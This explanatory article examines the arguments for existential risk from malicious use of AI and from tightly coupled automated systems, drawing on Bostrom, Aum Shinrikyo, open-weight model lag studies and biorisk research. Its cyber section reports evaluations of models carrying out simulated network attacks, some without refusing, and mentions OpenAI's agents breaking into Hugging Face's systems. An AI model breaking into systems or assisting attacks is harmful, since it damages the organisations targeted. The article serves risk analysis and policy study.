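# Existential risk from malicious use of AI and from linked automated systems: the arguments and the evidence

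## What the two arguments claim

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction, or a collapse or tyranny from which humanity never recovers. In the best-known account, called misalignment, developers build a system more capable than people, its goals turn out to differ from theirs, and it takes control. In two other arguments, the same sort of disaster happens without a takeover. The first is that AI will let malicious people do far more harm than they can today. The second is that automated systems that depend on one another can fail, or pull their owners into conflict, in ways that nobody intends or can stop.

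In the argument from malicious use, the danger comes from what the user wants, and the AI may do exactly what it is asked. The argument from linked systems is about how machines and the people who run them affect one another, which could be dangerous even if every machine works as its designers intended.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) defines an existential catastrophe as one from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent dystopia. A global catastrophe does severe harm across the world but leaves recovery possible. COVID-19, which killed millions of people and caused a global recession, is an example.

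Extinction would be worse than a catastrophe with survivors not only because more people would die, but also because it would prevent all later lives. Roughly 100 billion people have lived so far, the Australian Treasury (2026) notes, and trillions more might follow if humanity lasts. Even if those figures are wrong, the claim that a plague could kill everybody needs a separate argument from the claim that it could kill half of humanity. Popular discussion tends to blur the two. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) found that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society, which makes their probability estimates hard to compare.

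A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer often keeps it on company-controlled servers, where staff can block requests or cut off a user. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. According to ComplexDiscovery's *2026 AI Safety Report Flags Escalating Threats*, nobody can recall such a model after its release, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it offline, where no provider sees them. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser, with little human direction. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, worries that agents could keep large-scale crime going without human supervision.

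### Misuse, accident and structure

Analysts used to sort the dangers of AI into misuse and accident. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that this division leaves out a good deal. By their account, misuse is the unethical use of AI, most clearly when it is malicious, as when someone fakes a video to disrupt an election. An accident is harm from a system behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm, but the causes often go back much further.

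Their illustration is the First World War. On one prominent reading, Europe's railways helped to bring it about, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the trains, and the trains ran as they should. (Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge. The example would do its job even as a hypothetical.)

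Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this structural risk, and their discussion suggests a rough test for it. If the danger would have been much smaller had the last person to act been kinder or more careful, it is fair to call it misuse or accident. If it would have been about the same, the problem lies in the situation everyone was in. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving.

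Real cases can be hard to classify with this test. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system, which would make the crash an ordinary accident. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking. They feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and the company's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. The crash could therefore be attributed to accident, negligence or market pressure. Readers of the forum post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* debated a similar question. One took the post to mean that negligent but unintended events might account for most of the existential risk and belong somewhere between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered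 that people already use "accident" for failures they blame on someone, as they blame Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes.

Neither argument depends on how that dispute is resolved. Malicious use is clearly misuse. The argument from linked systems is mostly about structure but also involves accidents. A faulty part may start the trouble, but the links determine how far it spreads. Official usage has settled close to the 2019 division. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, a government-backed expert review, sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

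### The argument from malicious use

1. AI gives more people the means to cause mass harm.
2. Some of those people want to cause it.
3. Controls on access to AI, and defences against attack, do not keep up.
4. The harm that results can be existential.

The argument does not assume that AI makes people more malicious. For hacking, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors are after, but highly likely to make them faster, more efficient and able to work at greater scale. The AI also does not need plans of its own. People can plan the operation, choose the moment and hide it, while the system supplies skills they lack.

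The argument therefore depends on AI giving more people the means of mass harm. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. A chatbot that recites what any library holds provides very little uplift and adds little marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what existing tools make possible. Testing the argument requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't, because evidence that a model can provide dangerous information doesn't establish that AI gives more people the means of mass harm.

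The phrase "more people" is also ambiguous. Hendrycks and colleagues write that AI may raise the destructive capacity of both the general population and the most powerful people. The important change for terrorism is how many people can do serious damage, while for a dictatorship it is how much a handful of people can do, and their number might not grow. The argument covers both, but evidence about novices in a laboratory doesn't show what a general could do with a loyal automated army.

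The easiest claim to support is that some people want mass death. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released poison on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 13 people, and hoped to bring about the end of the world. One cult is enough to show that the motive exists, but it is very little evidence of how common the motive is. The Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI* adds that attacks on critical infrastructure have been limited partly because the states able to mount them hold back. Wider access is more worrying for that reason, since groups that answer to nobody may not hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues also apply the argument to recklessness. If many research teams could release a model with dangerous biological skills, the least cautious team decides for everyone whether it is released, however good that team's intentions.

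Most of the practical disagreement is about controls and defences. A developer can refuse requests or restrict who uses a frontier model, but neither measure affects an open-weight copy on a private machine. That leaves ordinary defences such as software patches, vaccines and police work. AI helps with these too, and the offence-defence balance describes whether it helps attackers or defenders more. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years", as Computer Weekly reported in *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026). The Center for AI Safety expects AI to improve cyberdefence but says that organisations often neglect the good practices already available. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024)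 argue that societies should adapt to advanced AI rather than rely on restricting it. If societies adapted fast enough, the malicious-use argument would fail at this step, even if access were widespread and many people intended harm.

Writers give the least attention to the step from terrible harm to existential harm, and sometimes take it without noticing. Hendrycks and colleagues open their discussion of bioterrorism by saying that engineered pandemics could be an existential threat, but close it with the much weaker claim that AI could let malicious actors cause "global catastrophe". Most of the discussion in between, such as the points about falling costs and the speed at which COVID-19 variants spread, supports the weaker claim better.

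The steps are worth separating because their probabilities multiply. If, for illustration, each of the four premises has a probability of one half given the ones before it, the conclusion has a probability of one in sixteen (½ × ½ × ½ × ½), which may surprise a reader who found every step fairly plausible. But the premises could come true by several routes, such as a pathogen or a seizure of power, and each route adds to the total probability. Because the last premise is only that the harm *can* be existential, the argument as it stands shows that existential harm is possible but not how likely it is.

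These concerns partly restate an old worry about dual-use technology, meaning technology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The argument for treating AI differently is that a general-purpose model can help with many kinds of attack, while a nuclear weapon does one thing, and that a trained model costs almost nothing to copy. This argument is stronger for open-weight models than for models that stay on a company's servers.

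### The argument from linked systems

1. Automation ties vital systems together.
2. Failures or conflicts spread through these ties faster than people can act.
3. Societies do not repair the damage in time.
4. The harm that results can be existential.

In *AI Accidents*, Arnold and Toner (2021) gave an early list of where links between automated systems might form. They expected machine learning to enter cars and planes, financial markets, power plants, hospitals and weapons platforms, and warned that its failures could cripple the systems around it. But a list of places where AI is in use does not establish the first premise. A hospital and a power plant that each run their own AI are linked only if one depends on the other, or if both rely on the same model and so share the same flaw. If one depends on the other, the result is a cascade, where one failure causes others, which cause more.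 If both rely on the same model, the result is correlated failure, where many systems fail together because they share a component.

Systems are tightly coupled when the links between them are so fast or so rigid that a failure spreads before anyone can step in. James Mickens, a Harvard computer scientist, described a small version of this to the Harvard Gazette (2026). He imagined companies buying automated firewalls for protection and allowing them to hit back. A firewall detects an intrusion, traces it to London or Berlin and responds offensively. Before long, the companies' programs are reacting to one another in real time, much as algorithms do in high-frequency trading.

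Some companies would put a person back in the loop, but a company that pauses to check may lose to one that doesn't, and a general may face the same choice with more at stake. The structural idea matters most here. Hendrycks and colleagues use it to describe automated warfare, in which accidents escalate beyond control before humans can intervene, and they trace this danger to competition that pushes everyone towards choices nobody likes. Better engineering of any single system would not remove that pressure.

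The third premise, about repair, doesn't specify how long "in time" is, and a number matters more here than in the other premises. Engineers who restore a power grid by evening prevent a disaster, but the same outage lasting all winter could kill a great many people. The danger depends on how long the failure lasts compared with how long people can live without the service, and on whether the tools for repair depend on whatever failed. In a slower version of the argument, no single failure is decisive, and many smaller harms weaken institutions until they can no longer cope.

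The last step looks harder in the argument from linked systems than in the argument from malicious use. A person who wants everyone dead can study the defences, try again and go after survivors. A cascade of failures has no such aim, so it stops when there are no more connected systems to break, and people who depend little on those systems are likely to survive. This reasoning would not apply to a cascade that sets off a nuclear war, or to one that an attacker starts deliberately, in which case the two arguments merge.

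### How the arguments developed

Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors set out the first widely known case in 2018, in a report of about 100 pages titled *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It covered three fields, as described in the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*: digital security, including automated hacking and phishing messages written for a particular victim; physical security, including drones and hijacked fleets of autonomous vehicles; and political security, including propaganda and surveillance. In all three, AI weakens the trade-off attackers normally face between striking many targets and striking each one with care. The report's scenarios looked five to ten years ahead. It granted that AI was the best defence against AI but denied that it was "a panacea", according to Security Today's *Could the Growth of AI Lead to a Boost in Cybercrime?*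 (2018). These claims concern means of attack and defences, and the report did not set out to forecast human extinction.

By 2023 it was central. Hendrycks and colleagues divided catastrophic AI risk into four sources and gave each a type of cause:

| Source of risk | What goes wrong | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | People use AI to do large-scale harm | Intentional |
| AI race | Competition pushes people to deploy unsafe AI or hand over control | Structural |
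| Organizational risks | Complex systems and weak safety practices lead to accidents | Accidental |
| Rogue AIs | People lose control of systems more intelligent than they are | Internal |

The argument from linked systems has no row of its own and draws on both the AI race and organizational risks. That may be one reason it is less familiar than the argument from malicious use, which has a name and involves someone who intends harm.

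In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that Hendrycks directs, also published a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, along with hundreds of researchers. The statement does not specify how AI would cause extinction, so a signatory might have had a rogue AI in mind, or a terrorist, or neither. It is evidence that informed people were worried, but it does not support one argument over another.

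In 2024, the research group AI Impacts listed ten separate arguments that AI is an existential risk. Two of them are similar to the two discussed here. "Catastrophic tools" concerns dangerous technologies that AI helps people invent and obtain, and "multi-agent dynamics" concerns competition that leads to results none of the competitors wanted.

More recent work tries to quantify single steps and make predictions about them. The Centre for the Governance of AI has published risk models of bioterrorism, cybercrime damages and computer worms, collected on its *Threat Modeling* page. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* ends with nine predictions about how such an attack may occur. Unlike most writing about extinction, these predictions are falsifiable.

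In June 2026 Anadolu Agency, the Turkish news agency, described a new report from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, one of the institutions behind the 2018 work. According to the story, the researchers expect AI to make sophisticated cyberattacks cheaper and available to far more people, and they regard cybercrime as perhaps the most immediate danger. They consider current models limited in biology and chemistry and do not call for a halt to AI development. The story is weak evidence of any new finding, because it omits the report's title and authors and the dangers it lists are largely those listed in 2018. It also includes no argument that the harms would be existential.

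Public debate over AI extinction scenarios intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI development, the Associated Press reported in *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). In October, Common Dreams reported in *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) on a study in the medical journal *The Lancet*. The study named malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats to human survival this century, but described the likelihood of either as low.

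## How AI could increase the number of people able to cause mass death

Very few people could kill a million others, even if they wanted to. The argument from malicious use depends on AI changing that. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the best-known account of why such a change would be dangerous. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a ball cannot be put back once drawn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been various shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

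### Easy nukes

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. But the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, before anyone knew how difficult a bomb would be.

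If nuclear weapons had been easy to make from materials like glass and batteries, the method could not have stayed secret forever, because other physicists would have discovered it too. Governments could have closed physics departments and confiscated the materials, but people would have hidden some, and scraps would have remained everywhere. Bostrom imagines extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroying city after city.

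Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition resembles the present world and has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law. Nothing can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

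Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP lasting over a decade. In a world of eight billion people, 15% is 1.2 billion deaths. That would be far worse than any war or plague in living memory, but it would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. Bostrom mentions an existential version of the hypothesis but sets it aside, because he is asking whether the danger would justify drastic changes in government, and a lower threshold is enough for that. A reader could therefore accept the hypothesis and still doubt that malicious use threatens human survival. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

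How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how destructive it is. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device. If a similar group could spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he would expect civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one such group would have to succeed.

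Some of his other vulnerabilities don't require anyone to have unusual motives. Technology might give rival powers a strong reason to strike first, or give billions of people a small reason to do something slightly harmful. Those cases belong under structural risk. The "easy nukes" case is the one that matters for malicious use. It assumes that if enough people can do something terrible, a few of them probably will.

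### The arithmetic

Suppose that N people can carry out a catastrophic attack, and that each has the same chance q of doing so successfully in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one successful attack that year is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

The table sets q at one in a million. All the table's numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured q for an attack on this scale.

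| Capable people (N) | Chance of at least one success in a year | Chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

As long as the risk of an attack is small, it grows almost in proportion to the number of people able to carry one out. The average wait for an attack is about 1,000 years with 1,000 such people, and between 10 and 11 years with 100,000.

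Bostrom also uses the figure of one in a million, but to estimate how many people have the motive. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. The q in the formula is smaller than the share of people with the motive, because it also includes the chance that such a person makes an attempt in a given year and succeeds.

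### What the formula leaves out

The people who gain this ability through AI would probably differ from those who already have it. Today's experts trained for years, work among colleagues who might notice something odd, and have careers to lose. A newcomer relying on a chatbot has less skill and is more likely to fail. If 1,000 experts each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing mass death in a given year, as before, and 99,000 newcomers each have a hundredth of that chance, the yearly risk is about 0.2%. This is double the original figure but far below 9.5%.

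However, newcomers may be more motivated than experts, since someone who goes out of their way to acquire the means of mass killing probably has a reason. If each newcomer in the example were ten times as dangerous, the yearly risk would be about 1.1%. AI could also raise the risk without increasing the number of capable people, by making existing experts more capable.

Few people have both the desire to cause mass death and the skill to do it. In 2001, anthrax letters sent through the US mail killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, though a 2011 National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. The sender was skilled, but some of the letters told recipients what they had been exposed to or advised them to take penicillin, which suggests that the aim was not to kill as many people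 as possible. The combination may be rare partly because a long technical project takes patience and usually other people's cooperation, and the despair or delusion that makes someone want mass death may interfere with both. AI might provide the skill that people with this desire lack.

The formula also treats each year's risk as independent, which would be wrong if the wish to destroy is a lasting trait. If each of 100,000 capable people has a one-in-a-million chance of being someone who would cause mass death, the chance that the group contains at least one such person is 9.5%. If it contains none, that remains true ten years later as long as the membership stays the same, so the ten-year risk stays near 9.5% instead of rising to the 63% the formula gives.

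Attempts can also depend on one another. Bostrom notes that after one nuclear attack of the "easy nukes" sort, everyone would know it was possible, and further attempts would become more likely. A shared method has a similar effect. Suppose that in one year out of ten, a newly published technique raises everyone's q to one in 100,000, and that in the other nine years no attack can work. The average q is still one in a million. For 100,000 people, the yearly chance of at least one success falls from 9.5% to 6.3%, but the chance of two or more rises from about 0.5% to 2.6%. This could be more dangerous, because hospitals and governments that can cope with one disaster may not cope with several at once.

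Finally, q changes as people defend themselves. To keep the risk at 0.1% a year while the number of capable people grows a hundredfold, defences would have to cut q a hundredfold too. Defences can improve greatly after an attack. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors after September 11, 2001, which made hijacking much harder. But a reinforced door also helped an attacker in 2015, when a Germanwings co-pilot used it to lock out his captain and then flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

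In the formula, reducing the number of people who want to do harm lowers the risk substantially. At N = 100,000, halving q takes the yearly risk from 9.5% to 4.9%. Bostrom guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut this sort of risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive the technology will be. It might let one person kill a million people, or a billion, or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from one to thousands. Halving the number of willing attackers helps only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. The formula gives a larger reduction because it fixes the size of the attack and assumes that attackers are scarce to begin with.

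This is why Bostrom thinks general protection would require extremely effective preventive policing. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI flags suspicious behaviour to human officers. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world GDP. He says almost nothing about the dangers of such a system because, he explains, they are already well known. They are serious, since a government that could watch everyone could also make itself impossible to remove. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way, and pointed to the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

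### Aum Shinrikyo and the rarity of such people

The best evidence about people who try to cause mass death comes from Aum Shinrikyo, the cult behind the 1995 Tokyo subway attack. It had thousands of followers in Japan and more in Russia, and some estimates put its assets as high as $1 billion. Its weapons makers included a chemist with a master's degree and a former graduate student in virology. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed several of its leading members for *Aum Shinrikyo: Insights Into How Terrorists Develop Biological and Chemical Weapons* (2011), which is still one of the most detailed studies of any such group.

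Aum tried biological weapons first and, as far as investigators could establish, killed nobody with them. Its members released what they hoped was botulinum toxin, without effect. In 1993 they sprayed anthrax from a Tokyo building, but later genetic analysis showed that they had used a vaccine strain, which doesn't cause the disease in people. Their attacks with the nerve agent sarin were deadlier. One in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 killed eight people, and the one in Tokyo killed 13 and injured thousands. But the cult had planned to make sarin by the tonne, and its factory never worked as intended. Its members rushed the Tokyo batch because they expected a police raid, and the sarin was impure.

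Aum had money, trained scientists and years to work, and police were slow to intervene, yet it killed 21 people and came nowhere near ending the world. This suggests that q is tiny even for people who try hard. But some of Aum's failures came from mistakes that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught. Danzig and colleagues compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which you learn little from the empty chambers about what happens when the gun fires. How much AI would have helped depends on whether Aum lacked information or lacked hands-on skill and good management. Trials of AI assistance in biology provide more direct evidence on that question than a case from the 1990s can.

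Researchers disagree about how many others would do the same. In 1975 the terrorism analyst Brian Jenkins argued that terrorists want many people watching rather than many people dead, because they would lose support if they killed on a huge scale. Aum and the September 11 attacks made that harder to believe as a general rule. Bostrom notes that both Aum and al-Qaeda sought nuclear and biological weapons, and thinks they would probably have used them. But al-Qaeda had political aims and claimed to fight for a community that it presumably wanted to survive. Wanting to kill thousands of enemies is very different from wanting to kill everyone, and a pathogen that spreads freely would also kill people on the attacker's own side.

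Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman found in *Existential Terrorism* (2023) that several violent groups have shown an interest in existential harm, but that their ambitions have vastly exceeded their abilities. They judged terrorists extremely unlikely to cause such harm in the near to medium term. That judgment rests partly on these groups' limited abilities, which AI might increase.

The historical record can't settle Bostrom's one-in-a-million figure. If nobody who would destroy civilisation has ever had the chance, the record would look much the same whether there were ten such people or a few thousand. Surveys would hardly help, since these people have good reason to lie. History does show that some such people exist and that, with the abilities people have had so far, they have killed far fewer than they hoped to.

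### How long companies can restrict access

If an equally capable open-weight model comes out a few months after a closed one, the closed model's safeguards have delayed misuse by only those months. The length of that delay therefore measures how much restricting access can achieve.

In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Using an index that combines results from many benchmarks, its researchers took the best open-weight model available on each day and measured the time since the leading model was last not significantly better. This test favours open models, because one counts as having caught up even if it scores slightly lower. When the open model had to score higher outright, the gap rose to six months. An earlier analysis found an average gap of three months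 between January 2023 and October 2025, so by this measure open models had not been catching up.

The real gap between open-weight and closed models may be wider than public benchmarks suggest. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. The forum post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a gap of four months would be closer to eight. But the post also cautions that some companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the models look further behind than they are.

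General ability is only a rough guide to dangerous ability. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on hacking tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short, single-skill tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and they had no active defenders.

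Neither result covers the largest recent advances. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded, and AISI does not claim to know whether open models will match them as quickly. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed US models. A newer open model, Kimi K3, did better than GLM-5.2 but also trailed the US leaders by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. In October 2026, Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newest leading open model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. This estimate and the earlier one of four to seven months use different tests, so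 the difference between them isn't good evidence that the gap has started growing again.

Cost is not much of a barrier. At listed prices, one full attempt at a network of this kind cost about $85 with the closed models in AISI's comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Safeguards did little to prevent attacks either. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and Kimi K3 helped with attacks without refusing. The most powerful open models are too large for a home computer, but according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, the organization found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year or less.

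AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone has something similar. How much this helps depends on what they have to do. A software company can fix a flaw within months, although its customers may take longer to install the fix. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, which was exceptionally fast. A six-month lag would have ended before they arrived. AISI also warns that its results cover only hacking, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

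A closed developer's restrictions only delay the spread of an ability unless open-weight developers hold back too. They sometimes do. For example, when Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, introduced GLM-5.3 in August, it at first gave access only to selected security partners (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). However, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing models' cyber risks reportedly leaves out open models (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*).

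### The risk AI adds

None of this shows that open models should stay closed. They let people keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and study how it behaves, and a great deal of safety research depends on them. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the case for restriction has to rest on marginal risk, and they set out six steps for assessing it:

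1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Establish how much risk there already is without open models.
3. Establish how well existing defences deal with it.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse, they found too little research to show how much open models added to threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. A typical weakness was that studies did not compare what a model provided with what a search engine would have found.

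Marginal risk is the difference between the formula's results with and without the model. If 1,000 people could already carry out an attack and an open model brings the number to 1,100, the yearly risk rises from 0.10% to 0.11%, so the marginal risk is 0.01 percentage points. A critic who quotes only the 0.11% is attributing to the model a risk that almost all existed before it.

The framework is useful, but it has a weakness when releases come in quick succession. If each new model is compared with a world that already contains the last one, every step can look harmless while the total risk keeps growing. If each release adds 10% to the risk, then after 24 releases the risk is almost ten times what it was at the start, though no single release accounts for much of the increase. The remedy is to also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the world before capable chatbots.

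The burden of proof is also disputed. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence before governments impose restrictions that have real downsides, and Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have since argued that AI is a normal technology that societies can absorb. Supporters of caution answer that nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, so evidence that arrives after the release may come too late to use. Each position is reasonable for some threats. Waiting for evidence about phishing emails does relatively little harm, because society can recover from a mistake. For a pathogen that could kill hundreds of millions of people, the evidence would have to come from controlled trials, because the restrictions are meant to prevent an attack.

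### Whether more AI favours attackers or defenders

The formula counts attackers, but defenders will have the same technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when both sides put more resources into a conflict. They used contest success functions, which calculate the attacker's chance of winning from each side's investment. In simple models of ground invasions and hacking, they found that growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

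A simplified version of the hacking case shows why. Attackers and defenders search separately for flaws in a program that has 100 of them, and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability. Defenders fix what they find, so attackers can use only the flaws they find that defenders miss. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, about nine are usable (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). The number rises to 25 at 50%, then falls back to nine at 90%, because the defenders have already fixed most of what the attackers find. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* connects this pattern to uses of AI that essentially scale up existing capabilities, such as automated searching for software flaws.

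By the same calculation, a head start helps defenders. If attackers find 50% of 100 flaws while defenders with a better model find 90%, attackers can use only five. Once attackers also find 90%, they can use nine, still far fewer than the 25 they could use when both sides found 50%. On these assumptions, a head start of a few months does lasting good if defenders use it to fix flaws.

For catastrophic attacks, even a few openings may be too many. At 99% on both sides, the program has about one usable flaw on average, but there is still a 63% chance that it has at least one. An attacker who needs only one flaw cares about that chance, which falls much later than the average does.

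The calculation also assumes that defenders try as hard as attackers and that their fixes reach everyone. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told The Next Web that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Papadatos, of SaferAI, called this overstated because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. They are partly talking about different defenders. Hugging Face has engineers who can start using a new tool during an attack, while many hospitals run old software that they can't easily replace.

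The calculation applies less well to disease than to software. A program has a limited number of flaws, and a fix can reach millions of machines overnight. A vaccine takes months to develop and longer to deliver. Even if AI sped up the design, people would still have to test, manufacture and administer the vaccine.

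## Whether AI helps people make biological weapons

Pathogens dominate the argument from malicious use because they spread by themselves. An attacker who wants ten times as many victims needs roughly ten times as much explosive or poison, whereas the victims of a contagious disease pass it on. If ten people catch it and every infected person infects two more, the twentieth round of infection alone adds about ten million cases (10 × 2²⁰). Real epidemics slow down sooner because people become immune or avoid each other. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) puts engineered pathogens in a different class from conventional weapons partly because they spread this way.

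The reasoning applies only to diseases that pass between people. Anthrax rarely spreads this way, so Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack in Tokyo would have stayed local even with a deadly strain. A study could therefore show that AI helps people make some biological weapons without settling whether it helps anyone start a pandemic.

### From intention to outbreak

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes a chain of stages an attacker has to complete. AI could help more at some stages than at others.

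| Stage | What AI might contribute |
|---|---|
| Someone forms the intention | Little, since the motive usually comes first |
| They settle on a biological idea | Chatbots can explain the science and help with planning |
| The idea becomes data, such as a genome | Design tools can predict or propose sequences |
| The data becomes a living organism | Chatbots can advise on laboratory work, and robots can do parts of it |
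| They grow and test the organism | The same help in the laboratory |
| They release it | Advice, which researchers cannot test in practice |

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that no one had credibly claimed that an AI model had suggested a new route to a biological weapon. The concern is that AI models make parts of the known routes easier.

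How much AI help matters depends on how hard each step was without it. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has an 80% chance of drawing up a workable plan and a 5% chance of then carrying it out in the laboratory, so its overall chance of success is 4%. A chatbot that guaranteed a workable plan would raise this only to 5%, while one that only doubled the chance of success in the laboratory would raise it to 8%. A trial that tests laboratory work is therefore more useful than one that relies on questionnaires, although it costs far more to run.

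Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials needed to make biological weapons. If that is roughly right, the question is how many people chatbots would add to that number.

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, argued for distinguishing between two kinds of AI that could help people make biological weapons. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may lower the barriers for non-experts, especially as the models become laboratory assistants. This would mainly increase the number of people capable of an attack. Biological design tools, which are trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences, would mainly increase the damage from each successful attack and could raise the worst harm an attack can do. Sandbrink warned that the two together could make more harmful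 biological agents widely accessible.

### Plans, tests and work on a computer

The first studies are now mostly of historical interest. In a 2023 classroom exercise at MIT, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to plan a biological attack, and the organisers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But, as Peppin and colleagues point out, the exercise had no comparison group, so it couldn't show whether the students would have done as well with a search engine.

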